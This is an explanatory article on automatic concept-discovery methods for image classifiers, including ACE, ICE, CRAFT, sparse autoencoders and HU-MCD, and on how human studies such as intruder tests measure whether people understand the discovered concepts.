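# Testing whether people understand visual concepts discovered automatically in neural networks

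## What a discovered visual concept is and what understanding it would involve

Concept discovery is a family of techniques for explaining image classifiers, the neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "police van". An algorithm called an extraction method searches the numbers a classifier computes for many pictures and returns groups of image patches that the classifier processes similarly. Each group is a discovered concept. Nobody chooses the groups beforehand and the algorithm doesn't name them, so a person has to look at the patches and work out what they have in common. Researchers run experiments to test how well people do this and whether it teaches them anything about the classifier.

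Suppose an extraction method returns a row of patches from pictures that a classifier labels "police van". Each patch shows a dark curved shape with some grey beneath it. One viewer calls the concept "tyre", another calls it "dark curve", and a third, looking at where the black meets the grey, calls it "road edge". All three readings fit the patches, but they have different implications for other pictures. If the concept is "tyre", hiding the wheels should remove it from a picture. If it is "dark curve", a black archway behind the van might also count as an instance. If it is "road edge", a van on a lawn would lack it, even if its wheels were visible.

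The example is close to a real one. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which extracts concepts by clustering segments of images. They ran it on the widely used classifier Inception-V3 and reported the tyre and the police logo among the most important concepts for the class "police van". The researchers supplied the words "tyre" and "logo", since ACE returned only the segments. The paper calls similar captions on other concepts "our subjective interpretation".

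Concept-based explanations are appealing because they aim to show what the evidence for a decision was, whereas older attribution methods show only where it was, by highlighting the pixels that mattered most. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the extraction method of that name, gives the example of an astronaut on the Moon whom a classifier labelled "shovel". A heatmap does not explain the mistake. The method returned two influential concepts that the researchers read as "dirt" and "ski pants", things that often appear in photographs of people shovelling snow. This is a much better explanation, provided the two readings are right.

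### Activations, clusters and directions

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. The first layer works on the pixel values, each later layer on the numbers from the layer before, and the last one produces a score for every class. The numbers a layer produces for a picture or patch are called its activations at that layer. Splitting a classifier *f* at a chosen layer gives *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)), where *g*(*x*) is the list of activations for picture *x* and *h* computes the output from those activations. Concept extraction methods work on *g*(*x*).

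A list of 2,000 activations defines a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, and patches that the network processes similarly have points close together. A concept can be a cluster of points around a centre. It can also be a direction in the space, in which case every patch has the concept to some degree, depending on how far its activations extend in that direction.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that ACE and CRAFT are versions of one procedure. The activations of all the patches form a table **A**, with one row per patch. Each method finds a set of concept vectors **V** and a table of coefficients **U** such that **A** ≈ **UV**ᵀ, so each patch's activations are roughly a weighted sum of concept vectors. ACE allows each patch exactly one concept, so its vectors are cluster centres. CRAFT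 allows several at once, as does a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of many. In the van example, a patch containing both rubber and asphalt has to go into a single ACE cluster, whereas CRAFT can treat it as part one concept and part the other.

The equation also has many solutions. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, stress that very different sets of concept vectors can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in how a sparse autoencoder is trained produce different sets with similar error. A discovered concept therefore comes from one of many possible decompositions of the activations. If people cannot understand it, the reason may be the choice of decomposition, and not that the network works in a way people cannot follow.

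### Labelled and discovered concepts

The earlier approach starts from a person's idea. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). An analyst who suspects that a network uses stripes to recognise zebras collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets, and the vector at right angles to the boundary between them becomes the direction for "striped". This is a labelled concept, meaning that a person defined it in advance and chose the examples.

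The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small push of the activations in the concept's direction would raise the score for that class. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would mean that the push raises the zebra score in nine out of ten zebra pictures. It would not mean that stripes account for nine tenths of the decision, because the TCAV score doesn't measure how much the class score rises. Kim and colleagues point out that a meaningless set of pictures also yields a vector, and hence a TCAV score. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

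To test a labelled concept, an analyst has to name it first, and may not think of the right one. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the list of concepts one might test is endless, and that people may fail to pick those that matter. In their results, the most important concept ACE found for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers checked. An analyst could have tested for jerseys with TCAV, but only after suspecting that they mattered.

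Discovery removes the need to guess what to look for, but the concepts it finds come without names. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) lists this among the limitations of unsupervised extraction. Somebody has to inspect the samples that score highest on each concept and think of a word for it, which takes considerable effort when there are many concepts, as there often are. For example, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders with 7,680 units for most of the models they compared. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) adds that some discovered concepts may have no interpretation at all. Another survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), counts ambiguous interpretation among the four main weaknesses of models that learn their concepts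 without human annotation.

A suitable word for the concept may also not exist. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and propose coining new words for the machines' concepts. This is a position paper and its demonstrations concern language models, but the premise is plausible for vision. The police-van patches might share some mixture of curvature, darkness and position that has no name in English.

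The name of a labelled concept can also be misleading. Rocchi and colleagues point out that labelled and discovered concepts are both directions in activation space and differ in how people arrive at them. The example pictures determine a labelled direction, whatever word the analyst had in mind. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because the CEOs wore suits and the direction partly represented clothing.

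### ACE's three requirements

Ghorbani and colleagues did not try to define "concept" exactly. They set out three properties that a concept should have if it is to explain a classifier to people:

- Meaningfulness. An example of the concept should mean something on its own, as a patch of tyre does and a single pixel does not, and different people should give it similar meanings.
- Coherency. The examples should look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts.
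- Importance. The concept's presence should be necessary for the classifier to recognise members of the class correctly.

Only people can ultimately judge whether a concept is meaningful and coherent. ACE has to approximate that judgment with the distance between activations in the network, and the paper acknowledges that things with similar activations may not look similar to humans. ACE can also separate things that people would group together, as when it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts that most people would probably just call "ocean".

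Importance concerns the classifier, and a concept is important if it is necessary for the right answer. Here too the measurement is looser than the definition, because ACE ranks concepts by TCAV score, and a concept can raise a class score without being necessary. The researchers also deleted the top-ranked concepts from pictures and recorded how accuracy fell. This comes closer to measuring necessity, but it removes the concepts cumulatively and so gives less information about any single one.

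A concept can easily be coherent and recognisable without being important to the classifier. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so its segments form a coherent cluster that people can recognise, but it is not important by the TCAV score.

### Five things "understanding" can mean

An experiment records what participants do, so it helps to define understanding as a set of abilities. In work on visual concepts, at least five abilities are called understanding.

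- Seeing that the examples belong together. The viewer can tell that a patch of windscreen does not fit in a row of tyres. This takes no words and no knowledge of the classifier.
- Naming the concept. The viewer says "tyre", and ideally other viewers say the same. The instructions for a rating survey in *FaCT* (2025) warned participants that a concept can be visually clear and still hard to find a word for.
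- Saying where the concept will appear in a new image. The viewer points to the part of an unfamiliar picture that should activate it. Colin and colleagues separate this from naming because either can succeed alone: a concept may turn up in predictable places and defy description, or be easy to name and hard to point to.
- Predicting the model's output. The viewer says what label the classifier will give to a new picture. For Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, this is the measure of understanding: someone who has grasped the rules a model follows can use them to anticipate its decisions.
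- Finding what the model relies on. The viewer judges which attributes of the pictures drive the decisions, including attributes that ought not to. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, built their study around this task.

Papers do not use the word "understanding" consistently. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) used "human understanding" in its user study to mean naming a set of images in one or two words, and "plausibility" to mean spotting an intruder and picking a matching image. A claim that people understand a method's concepts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the participants had to do.

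The police van example shows that a person can recognise a concept without understanding how the classifier uses it. A viewer shown the row of asphalt patches can easily see that they belong together, call them "road", and point to the road in a new picture. She may still conclude that the classifier recognises police vans partly by the road under them, which is wrong if the TCAV score is correct. She needed no information about how the classifier reaches its label to group, name or locate the patches. Sixt and colleagues make this objection to earlier studies that asked people to assign images to concepts. They argue that such tasks show that an explanation is accessible but cannot measure insight into the model.

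The row of dark curves can lead to a subtler mistake. A viewer who settles on "tyre" may be right about every patch and wrong about what the patches have in common. To find out, she needs pictures for which the possible readings predict different results, such as a van with its wheels out of sight, or at least a display of which pixels belong to the concept. The survey in *FaCT* used a similar case as a warning. A set of images seems at first to show the concept "black", but the highlighting does not cover the whole black region, as it would if that were the concept.

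Both mistakes stem from the difference between a clear explanation and a faithful one, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Colin and colleagues note that a full list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader, while a tidy simplification may be easy to understand but misleading. The *CRAFT* paper raises the same concern about concepts, since those that make sense to people are not necessarily those the model uses to classify.

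The five abilities, however, do not form a hierarchy in which each requires the ones below it. If a police van classifier is usually right, a person can predict most of its outputs by recognising police vans herself, without understanding any of its concepts. A raw score from a human study is therefore hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

### Chance level and baseline condition

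Chance level is the score to expect from someone who has learned nothing about the concept or the model. A participant who guesses one image out of six has a one in six chance of being right, or about 17%, and with two options the chance is 50%. When the task is to click on a concept in a picture, a random click is more likely to land on a concept that covers half the picture than on one that covers a corner, so Colin and colleagues set chance at the average activation over the picture and score each click relative to that. When the task is to predict a classifier's outputs, chance depends on the mix of test pictures. If the classifier labels 80 out of 100 pictures "police van", a participant who gives that answer every time scores 80%.

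In the baseline condition, participants see only images and the model's outputs, with no explanation. Chance level is the score expected from guessing, while the baseline score measures how well people predict the outputs using examples and what they already know about vans. Suppose participants who studied the concepts predict 80% of a classifier's outputs on a test where chance is 50%, and the baseline group predicts 78%. The concepts would have added two percentage points, and people could reach the other 28 points above chance without them. For the comparison to be fair, the baseline group needs as much to look at as the others, so Sixt and colleagues showed the same number of images in every condition.

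## Extracting the concepts and preparing what participants see

Participants in a concept study see a few pictures, not the network's activations. To produce those pictures, researchers decide how to cut up the images, which layer to record, how to group the activations, which groups to call important, and how to display them. Any of these decisions can make the same network look easier or harder to understand, so anyone judging a study needs to know how the researchers made its pictures.

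### ACE: clustering segments

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which Inception-V3 learned to classify. ACE handles one class at a time. For "police van" the steps would be:

1. Take 50 training images of the class.
2. Cut each image into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Do this three times, asking for 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from whole objects through parts to textures. That makes about 145 segments per image and 7,250 for the class.
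3. Enlarge each segment to the size the classifier accepts and run it through Inception-V3 as if it were a picture.
4. Record the activations at a late layer called mixed_8.
5. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, which looks for 25 centres and assigns each segment to the nearest one. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre and discard clusters that are too rare.
6. Rank the remaining clusters by TCAV score.

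The layer in step 4 is a compromise, because earlier layers are better for comparing colours and textures, while later layers are better for comparing objects. Using a different layer would give different concepts.

Step 3 causes the most trouble because segments have irregular outlines and the classifier accepts only rectangles of a fixed size. In the main text, Ghorbani and colleagues write that they stretch each segment to the input size without preserving its proportions, but in the appendix they write that they pad it with a grey that Inception-V3 treats as zero. Either way, the classifier receives an image unlike the photographs it was trained on. A tyre on a grey background may end up near other tyres because of its tread, or near a steering wheel and a round badge because all three are discs on grey.

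The filter in step 5 keeps a cluster that meets any of three conditions: its segments come from more than half of the images, they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or there are more than twice as many segments as images. These counts must be from before trimming, since a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments. The filter is meant to drop clusters such as a lawn that fills one photograph and has nothing to do with police vans. But it would probably also drop a fire station that stands behind five of the 50 vans, even if the classifier relies on it in those five images, and participants would then have no chance to notice it.

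### ICE: factorising feature maps

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) presented ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ICE uses the coarse map of an image that a convolutional network, such as Inception-V3, keeps as it processes the image, so it doesn't need to cut the image up. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, another standard classifier, this map is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. ICE treats each position as one row of a table, so 100 images give 4,900 rows.

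It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to approximate the table by a product **SP**. Each row of **P** is a concept direction, and **S** records how strongly each position in each picture expresses each concept. Neither factor can contain negative numbers, so concepts can only add to one another.

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues compared NMF with two other ways to factorise such a table, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. On ResNet50, PCA rebuilt the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. It was also by far the least stable. When the researchers extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, the instability score was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. Instability is a problem for a human study because the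 concepts shown to participants can change from one run to the next, even though the network is the same. PCA can also miss a concept that is present in every picture, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs, because such a concept adds nothing to the variation.

ICE is called "invertible" because multiplying **S** by **P** gives back approximate activations, which the rest of the network can turn into a prediction. Researchers can therefore check how well the concepts preserve the network's predictions, which ACE doesn't allow. Zhang and colleagues found that with 30 or more concepts per class, replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones reduced classification accuracy by 2 to 5%. The rebuilt activations were less accurate with fewer concepts, and in their human study they extracted ten per class and showed people five. A set of concepts small enough for a person to study may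 therefore account less well for the network's behaviour.

Importance is simple to compute at this layer because ResNet50 then only averages each number over the grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. One unit of a concept therefore adds the same amount to the class score in every picture: the concept's direction multiplied by the class weights. At earlier layers, a concept's effect differs from picture to picture, so ICE has to average it over pictures.

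ICE uses the same directions at every position, so two patches of grass with the same activations get the same scores wherever they lie in a picture. In the *CRAFT* paper, Fel and colleagues object that ICE finds concepts tied to one place, so that grass at the bottom of a picture counts as a different concept from grass at the top. This may happen in practice, but only if the network computes different activations for the two patches, perhaps because one borders the sky and the other the edge of the frame. Researchers using ICE can check whether a concept's highlights always fall in the same part of the picture.

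### CRAFT: crops and non-negative factors

CRAFT applies the same kind of factorisation to plain crops of the image, which need to be enlarged but not filled in. Fel and colleagues argue that crops suit modern classifiers because training usually includes them. They also choose images differently from ACE. For the class "police van", they would take every picture that the classifier labels "police van", including any mislabelled ambulances, because using only correctly classified pictures could hide biases that an explanation should reveal.

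The network processes each crop, and CRAFT averages the activations over the crop's area to get one row of the table **A**. It then approximates **A** as **UW**ᵀ, where **U** and **W** are non-negative tables chosen to minimize the squared error. **W** holds the concept vectors (the **V** of the general formula for extraction methods) and **U** holds the coefficients. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps **W** fixed and solves only for the coefficients.

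A small example has three crops, a layer with three activations, and two concepts. The rows of **W**ᵀ are the concept vectors, (1, 1, 0) for concept 1 and (0, 1, 2) for concept 2.

| Crop | Coefficient of concept 1 | Coefficient of concept 2 | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | (2, 2, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (1, 2, 2) |

The two middle columns are **U** and the last column is **A**. For example, crop 3 is 1 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (1, 2, 2). CRAFT would start with only **A** and work out the rest from it.

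In this case, only one pair of non-negative vectors rebuilds the table exactly, apart from changes of order and scale. A unique solution is not guaranteed for real activations. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may not be unique, although the solutions varied little from run to run.

But even a unique answer doesn't tell us what the concepts mean. Concept 1 is only the vector (1, 1, 0), and a viewer can't tell from the arithmetic whether to call it "tyre" or "dark curve".

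To check CRAFT, Fel and colleagues applied it to an untrained ResNet50 with random weights. CRAFT still returned concepts, mainly groups of crops with similar colours. They reasonably count the check as passed, because these concepts differ drastically from those of the trained network. But a row of crops in matching colours might look quite coherent to a participant, even though the network had learned nothing.

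### Importance by Sobol indices

To rank its concepts, CRAFT weakens them at random and measures how much the class score varies. For each concept *i* it draws a number *M*ᵢ between 0 and 1, called a mask, and multiplies the concept's coefficient by it. A mask of 0 removes the concept and a mask of 1 leaves it at full strength. CRAFT rebuilds the activations from the weakened coefficients and passes them to the remaining layers *h*, which compute the output *Y*. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

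*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all masks except *M*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*).

The numerator is the variance of the output when *M*ᵢ varies and the other masks stay fixed, averaged over all settings of the other masks. Dividing it by the total variance gives a number between 0 and 1.

For crop 3 in the table, suppose the remaining layers compute three times the first activation plus half the third. The masked activations are *M*₁ × (1, 1, 0) + *M*₂ × (0, 1, 2) = (*M*₁, *M*₁ + *M*₂, 2*M*₂), so *Y* = 3*M*₁ + *M*₂. If the masks are independent and drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each has variance 1/12, and the variance of *Y* is 9/12 + 1/12 = 10/12. *M*₁ contributes 9/12 and *M*₂ contributes 1/12, so their total Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1.

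Concept 1 has an index of 0.9, but it supplies 75% of the score (3 out of 4) when both concepts are at full strength. The index is higher because variance squares the weights, which exaggerates the lead of the stronger concept. The index also ignores direction. If the output were −3*M*₁ + *M*₂, concept 1 would still have an index of 0.9, although it would now count against the class. A participant who sees a bar labelled "importance" will probably assume that the concept counts in favour of the class.

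TCAV takes account of direction but not of size, so both concepts in the example get a perfect score of 1.

Total indices also include joint effects. If the output were *M*₁ × *M*₂, so that neither concept mattered without the other, each would have an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The indices add up to more than 1 because each counts the shared effect in full.

Fel and colleagues tested the ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts in order of importance, and by adding them in the same order. The class score changed faster with the Sobol order than with the TCAV order. This is decent evidence that the Sobol ranking is more faithful, though the test removes concepts in much the same way as the Sobol index does, which gives the index some advantage.

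### Merged concepts and concept maps

The last layers of a classifier separate the classes by pulling together the activations of pictures in the same class. Fel and colleagues point out that this can blend different concepts. A late-layer concept for "police van" might contain tyres, headlamps and strips of road, and a participant who found no common theme would be right. ICE works at the last layer by design, where importance is easiest to compute but merging is likely to be worst.

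To split a merged concept, CRAFT factorises again at an earlier layer. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept and applies the same factorisation to their activations at the earlier layer. From 5,000 crops it would take 500 and might split them into tyre, headlamp and road concepts. Fel and colleagues propose doing this for concepts that people don't understand, so somebody has to look at the concepts and decide which to split. If the researcher does this, participants receive a set that has already been screened for clarity. It would be safer to fix the rule for splitting before anyone looks at the concepts.

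CRAFT can also show where in a picture a concept lies. The simplest way is to hide part of the picture, solve for the coefficients again, and see how far the concept's coefficient falls. Repeating this for many parts produces a heatmap for that concept alone, which Fel and colleagues call a concept attribution map.

Faster heatmap techniques need the derivative of the coefficients with respect to the pixels. This derivative is awkward to compute because the coefficients come from an iterative solver, not a formula. CRAFT uses implicit differentiation, which computes the derivative from the conditions that hold at the solution and ignores the steps that led there. With any heatmap technique, the map shows where the concept is, not how much it matters to the class, so a concept with an importance index near zero can still have a bright map.

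### Sparse autoencoders

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually extract a few dozen concepts at most, from one class. A sparse autoencoder extracts thousands, usually from all classes at once. Researchers often apply it to vision transformers, a type of network that divides a picture into a grid of small square patches and computes a list of activations for each. If **e** is the list for one patch, the autoencoder computes

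**z** = σ(**W**ₑ(**e** − **b**ₚ) + **b**ₑ) (encoder)

**ê** = **W**_d **z** + **b**ₚ (decoder).

The encoder subtracts a constant **b**ₚ from the activations **e**, multiplies the result by a learned table **W**ₑ, adds another constant and applies a rule σ. The output is **z**, a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Each entry of **z** is one unit. The decoder uses a second table, **W**_d, to turn the units back into approximate activations **ê**, and training adjusts the tables and constants to bring **ê** close to **e**. Each column of **W**_d is the concept vector of one unit.

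The main variants differ in the rule σ. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, on randomly sampled patches from a vision transformer. ReLU autoencoders generally need a training penalty to limit the number of active units. The TopK rule controls that number directly by keeping the *K* largest values and setting the rest to zero. With *K* = 2, the values (0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 1.4) become (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4).

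In their comparison of six vision models, Colin and colleagues used *K* = 38, so in the models with 7,680 units, at most 0.5% of the units are active on any patch. A unit can therefore be inactive because 38 others were stronger, as happened to the 0.9 in the example. The map of a "tyre" unit might then have a gap over a tyre that shares its patch with many other things.

Researchers hope that sparsity will produce units with one clear meaning each. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) list three conditions that designers of these autoencoders aim to meet: many more units than activations, directions nearly at right angles to one another, and few active units at a time. They argue that an autoencoder can meet all three without its units meaning anything to a person. The conditions are at most necessary, and designers have tended to assume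 that the units match human concepts.

### HU-MCD: new segments and masks

A segment showing a tyre with a clean outline is easier to recognise than a square crop with some tyre in it. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) returned to segments and tried to remove the faults that ACE had introduced with them. Their method, HU-MCD, takes its segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on outlines that people had annotated, and keeps every mask that covers at least 1% of the picture. They used 400 pictures per class.

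HU-MCD passes the picture and the mask through the network together, instead of pasting the segment onto grey, and at each layer it discards the values that depend only on the hidden part. Balasubramanian and Feizi had developed this technique for convolutional networks. The edge of the mask is harder to handle, because the network computes each value there from a small window of both visible and hidden pixels. The original technique fills the hidden side with averages of the visible neighbours. Grobrügge and colleagues noticed that this could blur away the shape of a closely cut tyre by surrounding it with values similar to its own.

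They therefore apply the mask only after the first layer. In ResNet50 that layer uses windows of 7 by 7 pixels, so a thin band of the surroundings still affects the result, enough to preserve the outline. With a large background segment, however, the outline of the hole would reveal the object that used to be there, so they shrink any mask that covers more than 25% of the picture by the size of the window. They describe the scheme as pragmatic but not flawless.

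HU-MCD also groups segments differently from ACE. It clusters segments whose activations lie in a shared subspace and describes each cluster by its main directions, so a concept can be a set of several directions instead of one centre. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per picture, instead of a fixed 10 or 25. HU-MCD treats the part of the activation space that the concepts don't cover as a remainder, so the contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the class score. This holds only at layers followed by linear operations.

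Participants matched picture regions to HU-MCD's concepts far more often than to ACE's. The two methods differ in their segments, masking and clustering, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

SAM's segments are probably easy to recognise because they follow the boundaries that people draw around things, an explanation that Grobrügge and colleagues also give. But the network under study may not divide images the same way. If a classifier responds to the line where black rubber meets grey asphalt, SAM will cut the picture along that line and produce the tyre and the road as separate candidate concepts. Participants would find both concepts clear, even though the classifier uses neither.

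### Choosing what to display

Extraction produces vectors and scores, and researchers still have to turn them into something to look at. The main human studies of these methods made different choices:

| Method | What participants saw for each concept | Number of examples | Which concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (naming task) | Segments with the pictures they came from | 4 | Clusters that survived the filter |
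| ICE | Pictures with the concept's region highlighted | 5 | The 5 with the highest weight, out of 10 |
| CRAFT (intruder test) | Crops | 4, plus an intruder | Concepts and the sub-concepts split from them |
| HU-MCD | Segments | 10 | 5 at random from the 10 most influential |
| Sparse autoencoders (Colin and colleagues) | A synthetic image, and pictures with heatmaps | 1 synthetic, 9 natural | The 3 most important for each of 559 pictures |

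Segments show exactly which region the algorithm grouped, but without its surroundings and usually not at its original scale. ACE put two car windows in one concept although one was about twice as big as the other. This is reasonable for "window", but a display of resized segments can't show whether size matters to the concept. Printing the source picture next to the segment, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, restores the context but also lets participants judge the whole picture and ignore the segment.

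Participants who are shown crops have to guess which part of each crop shows the concept. CRAFT averages the activations over the whole crop, so a crop with a tyre in one corner and asphalt elsewhere may be an example of either. Seeing several crops does not help if they all contain both, which is likely when tyres always stand on roads.

Whole pictures with heatmaps keep the context and mark the concept's region, but the marking is less precise than it looks. ICE's grid has only 7 by 7 positions in ResNet50, and enlarging it to the size of the picture gives blurry blocks that don't follow the edges of objects. Zhang and colleagues rescale the scores from 0 to 1 and highlight everything above 0.5. If they rescale each picture's scores separately, some region always reaches 1, so even a picture with hardly any of the concept gets a clear highlight.

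Colin and colleagues made their heatmaps with RISE, a technique that repeatedly hides random parts of a picture and records how the concept's activation changes. They treat the maps as a proxy for the concept's true location. When they rescored the participants' answers with maps from another technique, the broad ranking of the models stayed the same. This supports the ranking, but doesn't show that any single map is accurate. They also found that concepts with activation concentrated in one spot were easier to understand than those with activation spread over much of the picture, where the heatmap gives viewers little guidance.

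To create a synthetic image by optimisation, a program starts from an arbitrary image and changes the pixels step by step to make the concept more active. This tends to produce noise unless researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking results. A synthetic image can show tyres without a road, but the constraints also shape the image, and participants can't tell which features come from the concept and which from the constraints. In the *CRAFT* paper, Fel and colleagues report that their synthetic images reflect the concepts shown in the crops, but they based this on their own impression.

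All these formats normally use the strongest examples of a concept. The nine strongest may all be tyres while weaker ones include archways and the rims of cups, so a participant can form a narrower idea of the concept than the network's activations justify. When a method scores small patches, which pictures count as strongest also depends on how the patch scores are combined. Chiaburu and colleagues choose pictures by their average activation over all patches, which favours pictures where the concept fills the frame. Using the maximum instead would favour pictures with one strongly activated patch.

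The choice of concepts can make a method look better than it is, even more than the choice of examples can. Ghorbani and colleagues admit that ACE sometimes returns incoherent clusters, but none of these ranked among the five most important for any of the 100 classes, so participants in a study restricted to the top five would never see them. Colin and colleagues left out units that were active on more than 10% of patches (between about 7 and 90 units per model), then took the three most important units for each picture. This is a sensible way to test concepts that matter to the model's decisions, but the result applies only to those concepts, not to the thousands of others in the autoencoder.

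When a study compares methods, differences in how the concepts are displayed can also affect the result. Grobrügge and colleagues generated each method's explanations according to its own procedure, so their participants compared both extraction and display. Zhang and colleagues clustered the same feature maps that ICE factorises, instead of ACE's segments, and showed both sets of results in the same format. Any difference they found must come from how the feature maps were grouped, but it is weak evidence of how well people would understand ACE as Ghorbani and colleagues built it.

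## Testing whether a concept's examples belong together

If a discovered concept means anything to people, they should at least be able to tell its examples from other pictures. Researchers usually check this with an intruder test. For the police-van tyres, they would take five patches from the concept, add one patch from somewhere else, shuffle the six and ask participants which one doesn't belong. A score reliably above the chance level of 17% means participants could see some difference between the intruder and the rest.

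Ghorbani and colleagues took the design from *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang and colleagues, 2009), a study of topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. Participants looked for the word that didn't belong in a theme. With images, the hard part is deciding where the image that doesn't belong should come from.

### The source of the intruder

An intruder from another class lets a nearly meaningless concept pass the test. If the intruder among the five tyres is a goldfish, almost everyone will find it. But they would also find it if the other five patches were a door, a windscreen, a badge, a tyre and a strip of road, because those all come from pictures of vans, even though they have nothing else in common.

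If the intruder is instead a police badge from the same van pictures, the tyres still pass, but the jumble of van parts fails because a badge fits in as well as anything else there. A steering wheel would be even harder to spot among the tyres, as it is also round and dark. Researchers can get very different scores for the same concept by changing the intruder, so they should report how they chose it. They could also report how far the intruder's activations are from the centre of the concept, which would let readers compare the difficulty of different trials on the same network.

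A clear concept can fail the test if the intruder looks too much like the other examples. For example, a participant who sees five patches from ACE's "wavy sea" concept and one from its "calm sea" concept may well miss the intruder. A low score can therefore mean either that the examples have nothing in common or that two concepts overlap. To tell these apart, researchers can test each concept twice, once with an intruder from a similar concept and once with an intruder from a very different concept of the same class.

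How the images are prepared can also give the answer away. Small segments look blurry when enlarged, so a participant may pick the one sharp patch among five blurry ones without considering what any of them shows.

### A near-perfect score for ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants a questionnaire of 34 questions, each showing six images, one of which was an intruder. The first four questions were for practice. The other 30 came in random order, 15 using concepts discovered by ACE and 15 using labelled concepts from Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the parts that show each concept. Participants found the intruder in 99% of the questions about discovered concepts (14.9 out of 15 on average) and 97% of those about labelled concepts (14.6 out of 15). Guessing would have given an average of 2.5 out of 15.

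These averages amount to about three wrong answers out of 450 for the discovered concepts and twelve for the labelled ones. The difference is too small to show that ACE's concepts are more coherent than concepts chosen by people, and both scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have detected a difference in either direction. Participants could, however, easily tell the segments of these ACE concepts from the images the researchers placed beside them.

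The paper doesn't say where the intruders came from. If they came from other classes, a score of 99% is unsurprising. ACE also trims each cluster, which makes the examples more alike before any participant sees them.

In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants two sets of four segments, one from a single concept and one drawn at random from images of the same class. Participants were asked which set was more meaningful, then described their choice in one word. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, or 14.3 times out of 15, where guessing would give 7.5. Because both sets came from the same class, participants could not have done this by recognising the class alone. The test is still fairly easy, since four tyres look more orderly than a tyre, a door, a pavement and a cloud, even to someone who has no idea what tyres are.

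### Intruders from the same class

In the intruder test for CRAFT, Fel and colleagues showed participants five crops, one of which, the intruder, came from a different concept of the same class. All the participants were unpaid volunteers. Of these, 36 worked in machine learning and had answered an announcement in the researchers' own laboratory or company, and 37 were laypeople. Each participant answered 15 questions about concepts and 15 about the sub-concepts that CRAFT splits from them.

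| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| *p*-value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Sub-concept preferred to parent | 76.1% | 75.0% |

In the first two rows, chance is 20%, or three of the 15 questions. Laypeople averaged about nine correct answers on concepts and ten on sub-concepts, so they usually saw what the crops had in common. But they missed the intruder in more than a third of the questions about concepts.

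The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if sub-concepts were no easier than concepts. The improvement is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 for laypeople but not for experts. However, the improvements were similar in size, at 5.9 percentage points for laypeople and 4.6 for experts, so these results don't show that only laypeople benefited. In both groups, the evidence that splitting a concept makes it clearer is suggestive but not strong.

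Sub-concepts might also score higher simply because the intruder is easier to spot. Fel and colleagues describe the intruder as coming from a different concept, and they don't mention taking it from another sub-concept of the same parent. If they used the same kind of intruder in both conditions, splitting a concept would make the other four crops more alike without making the intruder any more similar to them. For example, a parent concept might contain tyres, headlamps and road, while one of its sub-concepts contains only tyres. A police badge would stand out more among four tyres than among a mixture. Using an intruder from the headlamp sub-concept would test whether people can tell the new groups apart.

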